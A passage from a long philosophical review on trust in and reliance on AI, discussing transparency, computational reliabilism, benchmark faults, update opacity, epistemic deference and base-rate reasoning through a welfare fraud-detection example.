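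Durán and Pozzi ask why giving up checks should turn reliance into something else. People rely on light switches for years without monitoring them. Viehoff notes that if giving up checks were enough for trust, Kant's neighbours would have come to trust him merely by no longer comparing his walks with a clock. He also cites cases by the philosopher Emma Gordon in which someone seems to trust a person while still monitoring them.

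On C. Thi Nguyen's more demanding account, to trust something is to take an unquestioning attitude towards it. The person who trusts is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will do what she expects, and to brush aside doubts about it. A climber can have this attitude towards a rope, and everyone has it towards the ground. Nguyen thinks we could not function well without it, because a person who kept wondering whether the ground would hold would get little else done. When something we depend on in this way fails, the reaction can be stronger than disappointment, as in Viehoff's example of a violinist whose bow breaks during a concert.

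The two accounts differ on whether the caseworker with forty files to close by Friday trusts the system. She has stopped checking its flags but still thinks it is poor. If that counts as being willing to rely on it, she has simple trust in Ferrario's sense. She does not trust it in Nguyen's sense, because she has many doubts but no time to act on them. Nguyen's account seems closer to what most people would say.

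Nguyen's account also describes the claimant well. He has to rely on the system, but he checks his bank balance every morning and worries about the next letter, so Nguyen would say that he distrusts it. But the account leaves out how trust affects the person who is trusted. A caseworker may take more care because she knows a claimant is counting on her, whereas a climber's trust doesn't make a rope hold any better. Viehoff concludes that agent-centred accounts are better guides to dealings between people, while accounts like Nguyen's are better guides to how deeply we let technology into our lives.

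### Agents built on language models

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems made for specific tasks, because he considered general AI speculative. Agents built on large language models are harder to classify as narrow. The benefits office might use one to read claimants' letters, ask for missing payslips and update files. The agent might also write to a claimant, "I will make sure a caseworker sees this by Friday."

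The three premises are about caring and responsibility, so a wider range of tasks does not affect them. The apparent promise is more interesting, since Hawley ties trust to commitments. But if Friday passes and nobody has looked at the file, the claimant will need to complain to someone who can put it right. So it seems better to say that the office made the commitment, as it would have in a printed letter.

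Jones's later account is harder to dismiss because it requires responsiveness instead of goodwill. A developer could train an agent to take extra care whenever a user writes that his tenancy depends on the result. Ryan would call this a programmed response with no concern behind it. A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, might answer that responsiveness requires only responding in the right way.

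Some philosophers defend weak forms of machine agency. Durán and Pozzi report that Lewis and Marsh consider it unjustified "human exceptionalism" to deny that AI can have intentions. Chen thinks AI systems derive a kind of intentionality from the people who made them. Starke and colleagues compare AI to the Berlin key, which a resident cannot take out of the lock without locking the door. They regard the key as a minimal agent because it helps make people lock up. Agency this weak does little to meet the objection. Nobody would hold the key responsible for a burglary, and the same doubt applies to an AI system if its agency is of the same kind.

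Bryson adds that legal penalties deter people because people suffer when they lose money, status or liberty, and that there was no way to build AI systems that such penalties could deter in the same way. An agent does not meet this condition just by writing a convincing apology. If engineers built an agent that cared about people and could answer for its conduct, the third premise would be false, and the argument does not show that they never could.

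### The system within its institution

Another way to defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" is to accept that trust in machines differs from trust in people. On this view, both kinds of trust require reliability and something more, and both offer some assurance to a person who faces a risk. The additional element is goodwill or obligation for people, and a set of ethical features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy for AI.

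Supporters of this view point to skin cancer detectors that match specialists in tests but do worse on dark skin. This example does not quite show that reliability is insufficient, because such a detector is unreliable for patients with dark skin. A better example would be a fraud system that made few mistakes overall but made most of them about one nationality. An office would have a serious reason not to use it, though "unfair" would describe the fault more exactly than "untrustworthy".

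Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, complain that lists of such features never explain why they make a system worthy of trust. In their view, earlier accounts either limit trustworthiness to full agents, which makes the idea of trustworthy AI nonsense, or reduce it to reliability. To avoid both, they treat AI as a complex system within a larger institution. They apply this idea only to decisions about whether a person qualifies for some beneficial or harmful treatment, which would include decisions about housing support.

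On their account, a trustworthy AI system is competent at its task, responsive to the morally important facts of the case, and supported by public evidence of both. A fraud score alone could hardly be responsive in this way. Suppose a claimant missed a deadline because he was in hospital. The software may have no field for that, but the office can let an official read his letter and restart the payment. It can also publish how often such appeals succeed. If the office abolished these appeals, the whole system would become less trustworthy, even with the same software.

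*Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), a response to Simion and Kelp, similarly argues that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy agents around it.

This is close to Ryan's own position, although he rejects the phrase. Buechner and Tavani had used the auction site eBay as an example of trust in a network of people and machines. Ryan says that users rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the company to deal with fraudsters. He makes the same point about an airline. A passenger may resent the airline for bad service without resenting any particular member of staff, so trust in the whole does not imply trust in each part. Purves and colleagues could agree that the software is only a part, but unlike Ryan, they would call the larger system "AI".

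The institutional view seems the most useful for a public office because it directs attention to what a claimant needs, including someone who can correct a mistake. Its weakness is that the phrase "trustworthy AI system" still sounds like a description of software. A vendor could sell the same program as trustworthy to an office with a good appeals process and to an office with none.

### Responsibility and the word "trust"

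Critics of the phrase worry that it moves responsibility away from people. If officials call a system trustworthy, the public may think of it as something like an employee. When it makes a mistake, people may blame the system, which can't pay compensation or be fired. Viehoff quotes the philosopher Pepijn Al's warning that companies might appear to share responsibility with their AI systems, or to bear none. Bryson expects malicious companies to encourage this by pointing to a system's "autonomy". She opposes making AI systems legal persons for the same reason, calling them "the ultimate shell company".

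Some philosophers have argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning system does, because nobody has enough control over it. Ryan replies that companies already have a duty to make sure their products are safe, and that they keep this duty even when their products are more autonomous. He considers it a benefit if this makes developers more cautious about what they release.

Viehoff is not convinced that talk of trust causes the confusion. He cites research by Malle and Ullman as evidence that people who judge AI systems in terms of trust are no more likely to hold them fully morally responsible. If people did apply the word "trust" to machines while still thinking of it as a relation between persons, they could resolve the confusion either by no longer using the word for machines or by learning that it implies less there.

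He also thinks a ban would deprive people of the language of distrust, since machines that cannot be trustworthy cannot be untrustworthy either. People could still decline to rely on a machine, but the claimant does not have that option. Viehoff thinks people need to be able to express anger and suspicion about technology that powerful companies more or less force on them. He cites evidence that laypeople are more inclined to trust untrustworthy AI agents than untrustworthy humans, which would make distrust of AI more important.

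This argument has less force when there is an institution to distrust. The claimant can say he distrusts the benefits office, and this is probably the more effective complaint, because the office can respond. Viehoff's point matters more when people do not know who made a system or who decided to use it.

Banning the word "trust" would also still allow the easiest ways of evading responsibility. A press officer could tell the claimant that "the system flagged your claim" or that "the model is highly reliable" without saying who decided that a flag should stop a payment. "Reliable" might even make the evasion more effective, since it sounds like a test result. Naming the official who made the decision would do more to keep responsibility with people than replacing "trustworthy" with "reliable".

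Freiman shares the critics' worry about responsibility but does not expect the ban to happen. Governments in the United States, China and the European Union have built policies around "trustworthy AI", and he thinks philosophers would waste their limited resources correcting everyone who uses the phrase. He would rather they study how the public can take part in decisions about AI, and what can be learned from distrust about who holds power. For instance, if claimants in one district suddenly stopped sending in their bank statements, it would be worth finding out what they had learned about the office.

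## How can a system be shown to be reliable when nobody can follow its workings?

Even philosophers who deny that people can trust a machine accept that people can rely on one. The benefits office therefore needs to know whether its fraud system is reliable, but its staff cannot follow how the system turns a claim into a score. Philosophers call this opacity. Some of it may come from secrecy, since the vendor can refuse to show its code. But if the system is a large neural network, the vendor's engineers could see every number in it and still be unable to explain why it scored one claim high and a similar claim low.

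There are two main approaches. One is to make the system's workings at least partly visible, so that people can judge an output by how the system reached it. The other, computational reliabilism, is to accept that the workings will stay hidden and look for other evidence that the system gets things right.

### Three kinds of transparency

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three things a person might know about a program. One is functional transparency, which means knowing the algorithm the program carries out, or the general rules that turn an input into an output. Machine learning often removes this knowledge because no person wrote the rules. The engineers know how the network learned, but not the decision rule it ended up with. Programmers who write the rules themselves can lose it too. Climate modellers, for example, add "kludges", local fixes that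 make a model run but have no basis in theory, and these can change what the whole model computes.

Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about.

Run transparency is knowing what happened when a program ran on a particular occasion, including what the hardware did and what data went in. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its measurements, even if the algorithm and the code are faultless. Creel also puts biased data under this heading. Some courts use risk scores that depend partly on a defendant's earlier arrests. If police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crime, the scores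 will reflect that bias, and nobody could tell by reading the code.

A person can have any one of these without the others. The benefits office might want to know whether a score rises when the declared rent does not match the tenancy agreement, whether the code treats a blank income field as zero, and whether the scanner read this claimant's payslip correctly. A claimant who wants his rent money back may most need to know about the scanner, and the vendor could publish all its code without providing that information.

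Creel was answering philosophers such as Paul Humphreys, who thought that scientists should stop insisting on transparency where they can't get it and improve their black boxes by trial and error. She argued that partial transparency still helps people find faults. For example, Google researchers used an image-recognition network to generate pictures of what it classified as a dumbbell. The pictures included arms, which suggested that the network's training images had rarely or never shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

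### The regress of explanation tools

Engineers often use a second program to explain an AI system. One such tool, LIME, fits a simple model to the system's outputs for cases close to the one in question. If a diagnostic system predicts flu, LIME might list sneezing and a headache as factors in favour and the absence of fatigue as a factor against. Creel regards this as a partial form of functional transparency. The doctor learns something true about how the system treats similar patients, but the system itself weighed hundreds or thousands of small factors rather than a short list of symptoms.

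Durán and Pozzi ask why anyone should believe the explanation tool. It might miss an important factor, or its makers might have designed it to produce reports that suit a bank. Someone could build a second tool to explain the first, but the same doubts would apply to that one, and so on. Durán and Pozzi see only two ways this chain can end. It might reach a tool simple enough for people to check themselves, but there could be so many tools in between that the exercise would be pointless. Otherwise, people have to accept some tool without a good reason.

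The regress is less damaging than it looks, because people can test an explanation tool without explaining it. Suppose a tool reports that the fraud system flagged a claim because of the applicant's marital status. The office can change the marital status, leave everything else the same, and run the claim again. It could also try the tool on an artificial system whose rules it already knows. But if the tool passes these tests, its results are what give people good reason to believe it, not its transparency, so defenders of transparency would be relying on much the same kind of evidence as computational reliabilists.

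Even a true explanation may give no reason to believe the output. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used over 1,850 photos, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network's AUC was 0.954, meaning it had about a 95% chance of ranking a random photo from the criminal group above a random photo from the other group. Durán misreads this as classifying about 95% of faces correctly. Wu and Zhang then retrained the network with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about as good as guessing. They took this as evidence that the original network had found a real pattern.

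An explanation tool might correctly show that the curve of a man's mouth raised his criminality score. A judge reading this would know how the network reached the score, but she would have no better reason to think the man was a criminal.

### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Eyesight is usually such a process, and people were justified in believing what they saw long before anyone knew how eyes work. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations, and Durán later extended it to machine learning. On his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it produces true outputs most of the time. An output can count as true if it is good enough for the purpose.

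In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues argue that people generally already take this view of machine learning without saying so. That would explain why they use so many systems whose workings they cannot see.

Durán uses "reliability" to mean a tendency to be right, not just a good record. A system that was right about its first twenty claims by luck is not reliable. He proposes that people look for "reliability indicators" as evidence of this tendency. He compares these to our reasons for relying on a microscope, which include the laws of optics used in building it, the user's training, and a scientific community able to reject a bad observation. He sorts the indicators into three groups.

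Technical performance covers how well engineers have built, tested and maintained the system. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software properly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to catch a software failure.

A system fits with scientific practice when it draws on established knowledge of its subject. BenevolentAI, a system for finding drugs, used known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Wu and Zhang's network, by contrast, used nothing from the study of crime.

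The last group concerns acceptance by a critical community, which is more than popularity. When the proposal to use baricitinib appeared, other researchers warned that the drug might leave some patients vulnerable to infections such as herpes. The team behind the proposal agreed and urged caution for those patients, so the debate clarified when people should act on the system's output.

Durán argues that a system can do well on the first two groups of indicators and still mislead its users. He cites a network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but doctors wanted to know how patients would do if they all got the same care, and the asthma patients had been getting different care. If that care had kept them safe, a hospital that sent them home because of their low scores would have put them in danger.

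The benefits office could look for similar evidence by testing the system on claims whose outcomes it knows, asking fraud investigators and housing lawyers whether the factors make sense, and letting outside statisticians and welfare advisers search for faults. The outside criticism may be the hardest to get. Durán developed his account for science, where researchers publish their results and rivals challenge them. If a vendor keeps its system secret, outsiders may know too little about it to offer useful criticism.

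### Objections to computational reliabilism

A reliable system can still make a terrible mistake. Durán and Pozzi imagine a generally accurate medical system that tells one cancer patient he is healthy, and ask whether doctors are entitled to go on relying on it, since it is still reliable under computational reliabilism. Durán accepts that any reliable process sometimes fails, but says a system stops being reliable if its failures persist. This addresses how often a system fails but not how much harm each failure does. To account for harm, people have to require a higher success rate where mistakes are worse, which is a decision about the system's use that no indicator can settle.

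Durán and Pozzi also worry about what they call "the tyranny of the few". Nobody is likely to have every relevant indicator for a system, so the few that are available may have too much influence. This is a serious problem for the benefits office, because the vendor can choose which test results to show it. They reply that indicators come from independent sources, so a weakness in one need not affect the others. They admit that nobody knows how many are enough. Durán also has no general method for weighing indicators that conflict, such as when a system does well in tests but experts think its reasoning is absurd.

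The purpose of the indicators is also unclear. Suppose Wu and Zhang's network had classified new faces correctly 95% of the time, in every country and under every police force. By Durán's definition, it would be reliable, and people would be justified in believing its outputs. Yet he treats fit with established knowledge as necessary, so he would presumably still reject the outputs.

The account is more consistent if the indicators are only evidence of reliability. The network's isolation from research on crime would then be a good reason to doubt, as Durán does, that it would work on a larger and more varied set of photos. But if the network did work on those photos, its isolation would not be a reason to ignore the results. Whether a court may judge people by their faces is a moral question, and the answer could be no even if the network were accurate.

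### Reliable at what, and how often

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) points out that a person who believes a model's outputs will be right as often as the model is accurate "over the relevant set of situations". Much of the difficulty is in deciding which situations are relevant. IBM's cancer system, Watson for Oncology, had some success in the United States, though critics thought that the company exaggerated it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Durán suggests that the system was only "locally reliable". (Agreement with local doctors is not quite the same as accuracy, since the doctors may be wrong.)

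Judgements of reliability can also change within one office. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, objects to the suggestion that when a person and a system disagree, one should defer to whichever is more reliable. He argues that people can assess reliability at many levels, and that the comparison may come out differently at each. Suppose the fraud system judges 90% of all claims correctly and an experienced caseworker judges 85% correctly. Among self-employed claimants, the system might judge only 60% correctly and the caseworker 80%. For a self-employed claimant, the narrower comparison seems the better guide, but he may also be a student or have just moved from abroad, which would put him in a still narrower group. A narrower group fits him better but contains fewer past cases to learn from.

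*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines computational reliabilism relative to a task. It adds that a system's reliability gives people only defeasible reasons to use its outputs, which means that further evidence can defeat those reasons. For example, a caseworker who learns that a claimant's payslip was scanned upside down has reason to doubt the system's output for that claim, however good the system's record is.

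A claim of reliability also needs a success rate. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours for a 50% success rate. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an 80% success rate.

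So the model's time horizon is at least five times longer when the required success rate is 50% rather than 80%. An advertisement could accurately quote the longer figure, but a manager who gave the model jobs that each take a skilled person two days should expect about half of them to fail. Even the shorter figure allows one failure in five, and neither figure shows how long a task the model could complete 99% of the time. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which is why the longer figure is only a lower bound.

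### When the test is faulty

Jacovi and colleagues noted that trust based on test results is really trust in the test. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was once a standard measure of how well AI models write code. For each problem, a model has to fix a fault in real software, and automated tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026, and The Decoder reported on the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

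The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because the auditors had picked the problems where faults were most likely to show up. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

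Faulty tests lower scores by marking good solutions as wrong, while a model that has already seen a problem may score higher by solving it from memory. Nobody can therefore correct the earlier scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. A small lead of one model over another might reflect better programming or better recall. OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

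The benefits office could run into both problems. If its old files wrongly label honest claimants as fraudulent, a system that clears them will be marked wrong. And if the vendor trained the system on the files the office uses to test it, the system may do much better on the test than on new claims. The office would need to reinvestigate a sample of the old claims and set aside for testing some files that the vendor has never had.

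### Why evidence expires

A sound test can become out of date if conditions change. Engineers use the term "drift" when the data a system receives come to differ from the data its developers used to build it. For example, the government might change the rules on housing support so that many students can claim for the first time. The data used to build the fraud system would include no claims like theirs, and last year's test results would not cover them.

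*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how engineers monitor for drift by comparing recent inputs with the training data. If the difference passes a threshold, they investigate, retrain the model, or withdraw it. This comparison is quick, but it cannot show whether the system's answers are still right. A wave of student claims might look unusual without causing extra errors, and fraudsters might learn to submit claims that look exactly like honest ones. To detect such fraud, the office would have to keep investigating a random sample of claims, including some that the system had passed.

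### Updates that users cannot see

Retraining can keep a system accurate, but it also creates what Hatherley named "update opacity", in which expert users cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same case. A caseworker may have learned over several months which kinds of flag are usually sound. If the vendor updates the system overnight, her experience may no longer apply, and she may see no warning of this on her screen.

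Ferrario and Hatherley distinguish several causes. Perhaps nobody recorded what changed. The record may be buried in technical documents that users have no time to read. Or users may read it and learn only that the engineers adjusted some weights, which does not help them decide what to do with a flag.

An invented example illustrates the problem. A hospital system advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer him to a specialist centre, or wait. An upgrade to the hospital's scanners changes the images slightly, so the provider retrains the model. Its overall accuracy improves a little, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its advice on borderline cases changes more often than before. If a doctor who does not know this makes a bad decision four days later, the provider can show that the system stayed within its approved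 limits and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

Telling users about every update would overwhelm them, but stopping updates would let the system go out of date. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose that the provider measure several aspects of the system's performance when it first goes into use and again after each update. If the total difference from the first measurements is above a threshold, the provider has to tell users. In the hospital, the notice might be a short message on the doctors' screen that recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed, with more detail for anyone who wants it.

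One simple way to calculate the difference is to add up the changes in each measure, ignoring whether they are increases or decreases. Suppose the benefits office tracks three measures:

| Measure | At first use | After update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all flags that are sound | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Share of flags on self-employed claimants that are sound | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Share of flags that fall on self-employed claimants | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

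The total is 0.22. If the threshold is 0.15, the vendor has to tell the caseworkers about the update, even though the system has become slightly more accurate overall. If the office had tracked only overall accuracy, the total would have been 0.01 and nobody would have heard about the update.

The rule therefore depends heavily on what the provider chooses to measure. An update might leave all three figures the same but flag hundreds of different people. The total would be zero, even though this is the kind of change that defines update opacity. The office could detect such changes by running a fixed set of old claims through both versions and counting how many outputs differ. It would also have to decide when to reset the starting point. A caseworker who joined last month never used the original version, so she may not be able to tell from a comparison with it whether the system has changed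 since she learned to use it.

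## When should people accept a system's output over their own judgement, and do they?

Even if the benefits office knew exactly how reliable its fraud-detection system was, a caseworker would still have to decide what to do when the system flagged a claim that looked honest to her. If she stops the payment because of the flag, she defers to the system. Whether she should defer depends on how her judgement compares with the system's and how much harm a mistake would do.

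### Raz's test

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks a similar question about governments and other authorities, namely how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. According to his "normal justification thesis", the normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that she would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following their directives than by trying to follow those reasons herself.

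The caseworker already has good reason to stop fraudulent payments and leave honest ones alone. Whether following the flags would help her do that depends on how accurate her own judgement is. A new recruit who judges 60% of files correctly might do better by following a system that judges 80% correctly, while a colleague who judges 90% correctly would do worse.

Raz applies the test only to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. A dating app might pick a better husband for a woman than she would, but most people would say the choice is hers even if she makes it badly. The caseworker has no similar right to decide for herself whether a stranger gets his rent money.

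Raz also holds that an authority's directive should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them. He calls this pre-emption. One argument for it is that a person who adds the directive to reasons it already reflects will count those reasons twice. For example, suppose the system flagged a claim because the declared rent did not match the tenancy agreement. A caseworker who treats the flag and the mismatch as two separate signs of fraud overestimates the evidence.

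Stephen Darwall objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that Raz's test provides "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. Someone might save more for retirement by doing everything her financially expert neighbour says, but that does not give the neighbour a right to order her about. Similarly, Raz's test could at most show that a caseworker would be wise to follow the software's flags. If she has a duty to follow them, it comes from the director who told her to.

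### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended pre-emption from action to belief. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) describes her theory as saying that a person should replace her existing evidence with an authority's testimony. Benjamin Lange considers the same idea for AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. On the definition he adopts, an epistemic authority is roughly someone who is much better placed than you to find out the truth in some field, who is able and prepared to help you do so, and whom you correctly recognise as such. He thinks some AI systems may qualify, at least if reliability matters and having beliefs does not.

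Others disagree. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that high accuracy does not make an AI system an expert, and that it can have only a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls such systems "cognitive artifacts", which help people reach answers more reliably but have no expertise or judgement of their own. It also notes that many people grant epistemic authority to a calculator.

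Whether a system counts as an expert probably matters less than it seems to when people decide whether to accept its output. Nobody considers a calculator an expert, but a shopkeeper who gets a different total by hand should usually accept the calculator's. The distinction matters more in unusual cases, because a human expert may notice that someone has asked the wrong question. If the shopkeeper enters another shop's figures by mistake, the calculator will add them correctly without detecting the error.

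The main argument for replacing your own reasons with a source's answer is based on track records. If a source is right more often than you are, you will usually lose accuracy by compromising between its answers and yours. Suppose the office tests a caseworker and its system separately on 100 closed files, asking whether each claim is fraudulent. The caseworker gets 85 right and the system gets 90.

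| Result | Files |
|---|---|
| Both are right | 78 |
| Only the system is right | 12 |
| Only the caseworker is right | 7 |
| Both are wrong | 3 |

If she always defers, she will get 90 files right. If she settles the 19 disagreements by tossing a coin, she will get 87.5 right on average. But if she could tell which 7 files the system had got wrong and she had got right, she would get 97 right.

So pre-emption is a good rule for someone who can't tell when the system is wrong, but someone who can tell will make avoidable mistakes by following it. Compared with always deferring, she gains one correct decision each time she overrides a wrong output and loses one each time she overrides a right one. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps only when she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it. She is right in only 7 of the 19 disagreements, about 37%, so she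 has to choose carefully which outputs to override.

Lange argues that the usual objections to pre-emption are more serious for AI than for human authorities. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record already accounts for whatever they know. A human adviser may hesitate or contradict herself, which warns the listener, but many AI systems give no such signs. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of a system's unexplained diagnosis has no reasons left with which to question it.

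He therefore recommends that users treat a system's output as one reason among others. By default they should still defer to a system with a well-established advantage. They should withhold or reconsider their deference if the question lies outside the field where the system has been validated, if there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have evidence the system plausibly did not take into account.

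The last exception would cover a caseworker who got a call that morning from the claimant's landlord explaining the mismatch in the rent. It is also the easiest exception to abuse, because people who dislike an output can usually find something the system may have missed. The office could check for this by recording the reason for each override and later investigating a sample. If the overrides were right 30% of the time, staff would do better to make fewer.

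### How a novice can choose an expert

Raz's test requires people to know who is more reliable, and those who most need help are often least able to find out. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson could be justified in believing one expert over another when the two disagree. He discusses five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

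Laypeople can rarely judge the arguments directly, because they can't tell whether the technical premises are true. Goldman suggests they can sometimes judge how well each expert argues. If one expert answers every objection and her rival never manages to, that is some evidence that she knows more. Goldman is more doubtful about quickness and smoothness, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can show both without knowing more. Smoothness is an even poorer guide with a chatbot, which can produce a fluent answer in seconds on almost any subject, including subjects it often gets wrong.

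Agreement among experts can also mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. In general, if one expert already believes a claim, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if

P(second agrees | first agrees, claim true) > P(second agrees | first agrees, claim false).

Given that the first expert believes the claim, the second must be more likely to agree with her when it is true than when it is false. Two scientists who ran separate experiments would usually meet this condition. So would a scientist who heard a colleague's reasons, looked for flaws in them, and found none. Getting the same answer from one chatbot three times is much weaker evidence, and three chatbots from different companies may repeat the same mistake if the companies trained them on much the same text.

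Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that opinions can add evidence even when they are not independent, and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. If a follower chose her guru carefully from among many, her choice is some evidence that he is good. But a caseworker who agrees with a flag because the director told her to has made no such choice, so her agreement does not provide this kind of evidence.

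An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This difference is a good reason for the benefits office to want accuracy figures from someone other than the vendor, although it does not prove that the company-sponsored studies were wrong, since companies might choose to test more promising drugs.

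Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise a novice can get. An ordinary person in 2001 could not work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether an expert's prediction was right. A driver who cannot repair her car can still tell whether it starts after a mechanic has worked on it. Novices can therefore discover that someone has expertise without acquiring it themselves.

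He admits that this often fails in practice, since a juror can't look up the past record of two expert witnesses who contradict each other. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and doubts that laypeople can reliably reach a better justified judgement in such cases. One advantage of AI is that an office can run the same program on thousands of old claims, which it could never ask an expert witness to assess. But the office learns whether a flag was right only if someone investigates the claim, and a claimant can't see the results.

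### When most flags are wrong

A good track record can also mislead people if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose the office receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. The system catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and clears 95% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

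The system classifies 94,950 claims correctly, so a salesperson could truthfully call it about 95% accurate. But only 900 of its 5,850 flags, or about 15%, are correct. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on honest claims produces far more false flags than true ones.

By contrast, about 99.9% of the claims the system clears are honest. A caseworker might reasonably defer to the system when it clears a claim but not when it flags one, even though both outputs come from the same program with the same accuracy. Overall accuracy is a particularly poor guide when fraud is rare. A program that cleared every claim without reading it would be more accurate than this system, at 99%, but would never catch a fraudster.

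How likely a flag has to be right depends on what the office does with it. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true flag, H the harm of acting on a false one, and p the probability that the flag is right. Acting does more good than harm on average if

pB > (1 − p)H, which is the same as p > H/(B + H).

If acting on a wrong flag does as much harm as acting on a correct one does good, a flag has to be more than 50% likely to be right to justify acting on it. If stopping an honest claimant's rent does nine times as much harm as stopping a fraudulent payment does good, the threshold is 9/(1 + 9), or 90%. A flag with a 15% chance of being right is far below that. Acting on every flag would produce 900 units of benefit and 44,550 units of harm.

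To reach the threshold while catching the same 900 frauds, the system could wrongly flag at most 100 of the 99,000 honest claims, which means clearing about 99.9% of them instead of 95%. No statistical test can show that H is nine times B, because that is a judgement about how bad it is to leave an honest person without rent money. The office makes that judgement on behalf of claimants, who bear the harm.

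The same flag may justify a milder response. Suppose the benefit of reading a fraudulent claimant's file is ten times the harm of wasting staff time on an honest claimant's file. The threshold is then 1/11, or about 9%, so the office should have someone read every flagged file. The figures do not support its practice of stopping the money before anyone reads the file.

A caseworker's review helps only if she forms her own view. Suppose she correctly identifies 85% of the fraudulent files and 85% of the honest ones, and her mistakes are independent of the system's. Of the 5,850 flagged claims, she would confirm 765 frauds and wrongly confirm about 743 honest claims, so about 51% of confirmed flags would be correct. If a second reviewer, equally accurate and independent, also had to agree, that share would rise to about 85%, still below 90%.

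If both reviewers confirmed whatever the system flagged, three apparent authorities would agree on every case, but the flags would still be right only 15% of the time. The reviewers would be like the guru's followers in Goldman's example.

### Measuring reliance on advice

Research on automation has found that people rely on automated systems both too much and too little. Automation bias is a tendency to over-rely on a system's output, often because the user thinks the system is superior. Algorithm aversion is an unwillingness to use an algorithm's advice even when it would help. Everett and colleagues report that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, especially on a task they consider easy. A caseworker who saw a system flag a claim over an obvious typing error might therefore reject its next ten flags, including some correct ones.

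For a long time, researchers mainly asked people how much they trusted a system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies, selected from 729 search results, that looked instead at whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. In most of these studies, people answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer, so researchers could see how the advice affected their answers.

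The review identifies three ways to score the results. In the traditional approach, used by ten studies, accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice counts as under-reliance. Another ten used what the review calls the appropriateness view, which looks only at cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's was correct, but not both. It measures how often people who were wrong at first switched to the AI's correct answer, and how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

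The 100 closed files illustrate the difference. Suppose the caseworker now sees the system's output after making her own judgement, and changes her answer only when the two disagree. She switches in 9 of the 12 files where only the system was right, and keeps her answer in 3 of the 7 files where only she was right.

On the appropriateness view, her reliance on the AI scores 9/12 (75%) and her reliance on herself scores 3/7 (about 43%). On the traditional view, she over-relied in 7 of the 10 files where the system was wrong. Those 7 include 3 files that she also got wrong on her own. The appropriateness view excludes these 3 because they don't show whether the advice influenced her.

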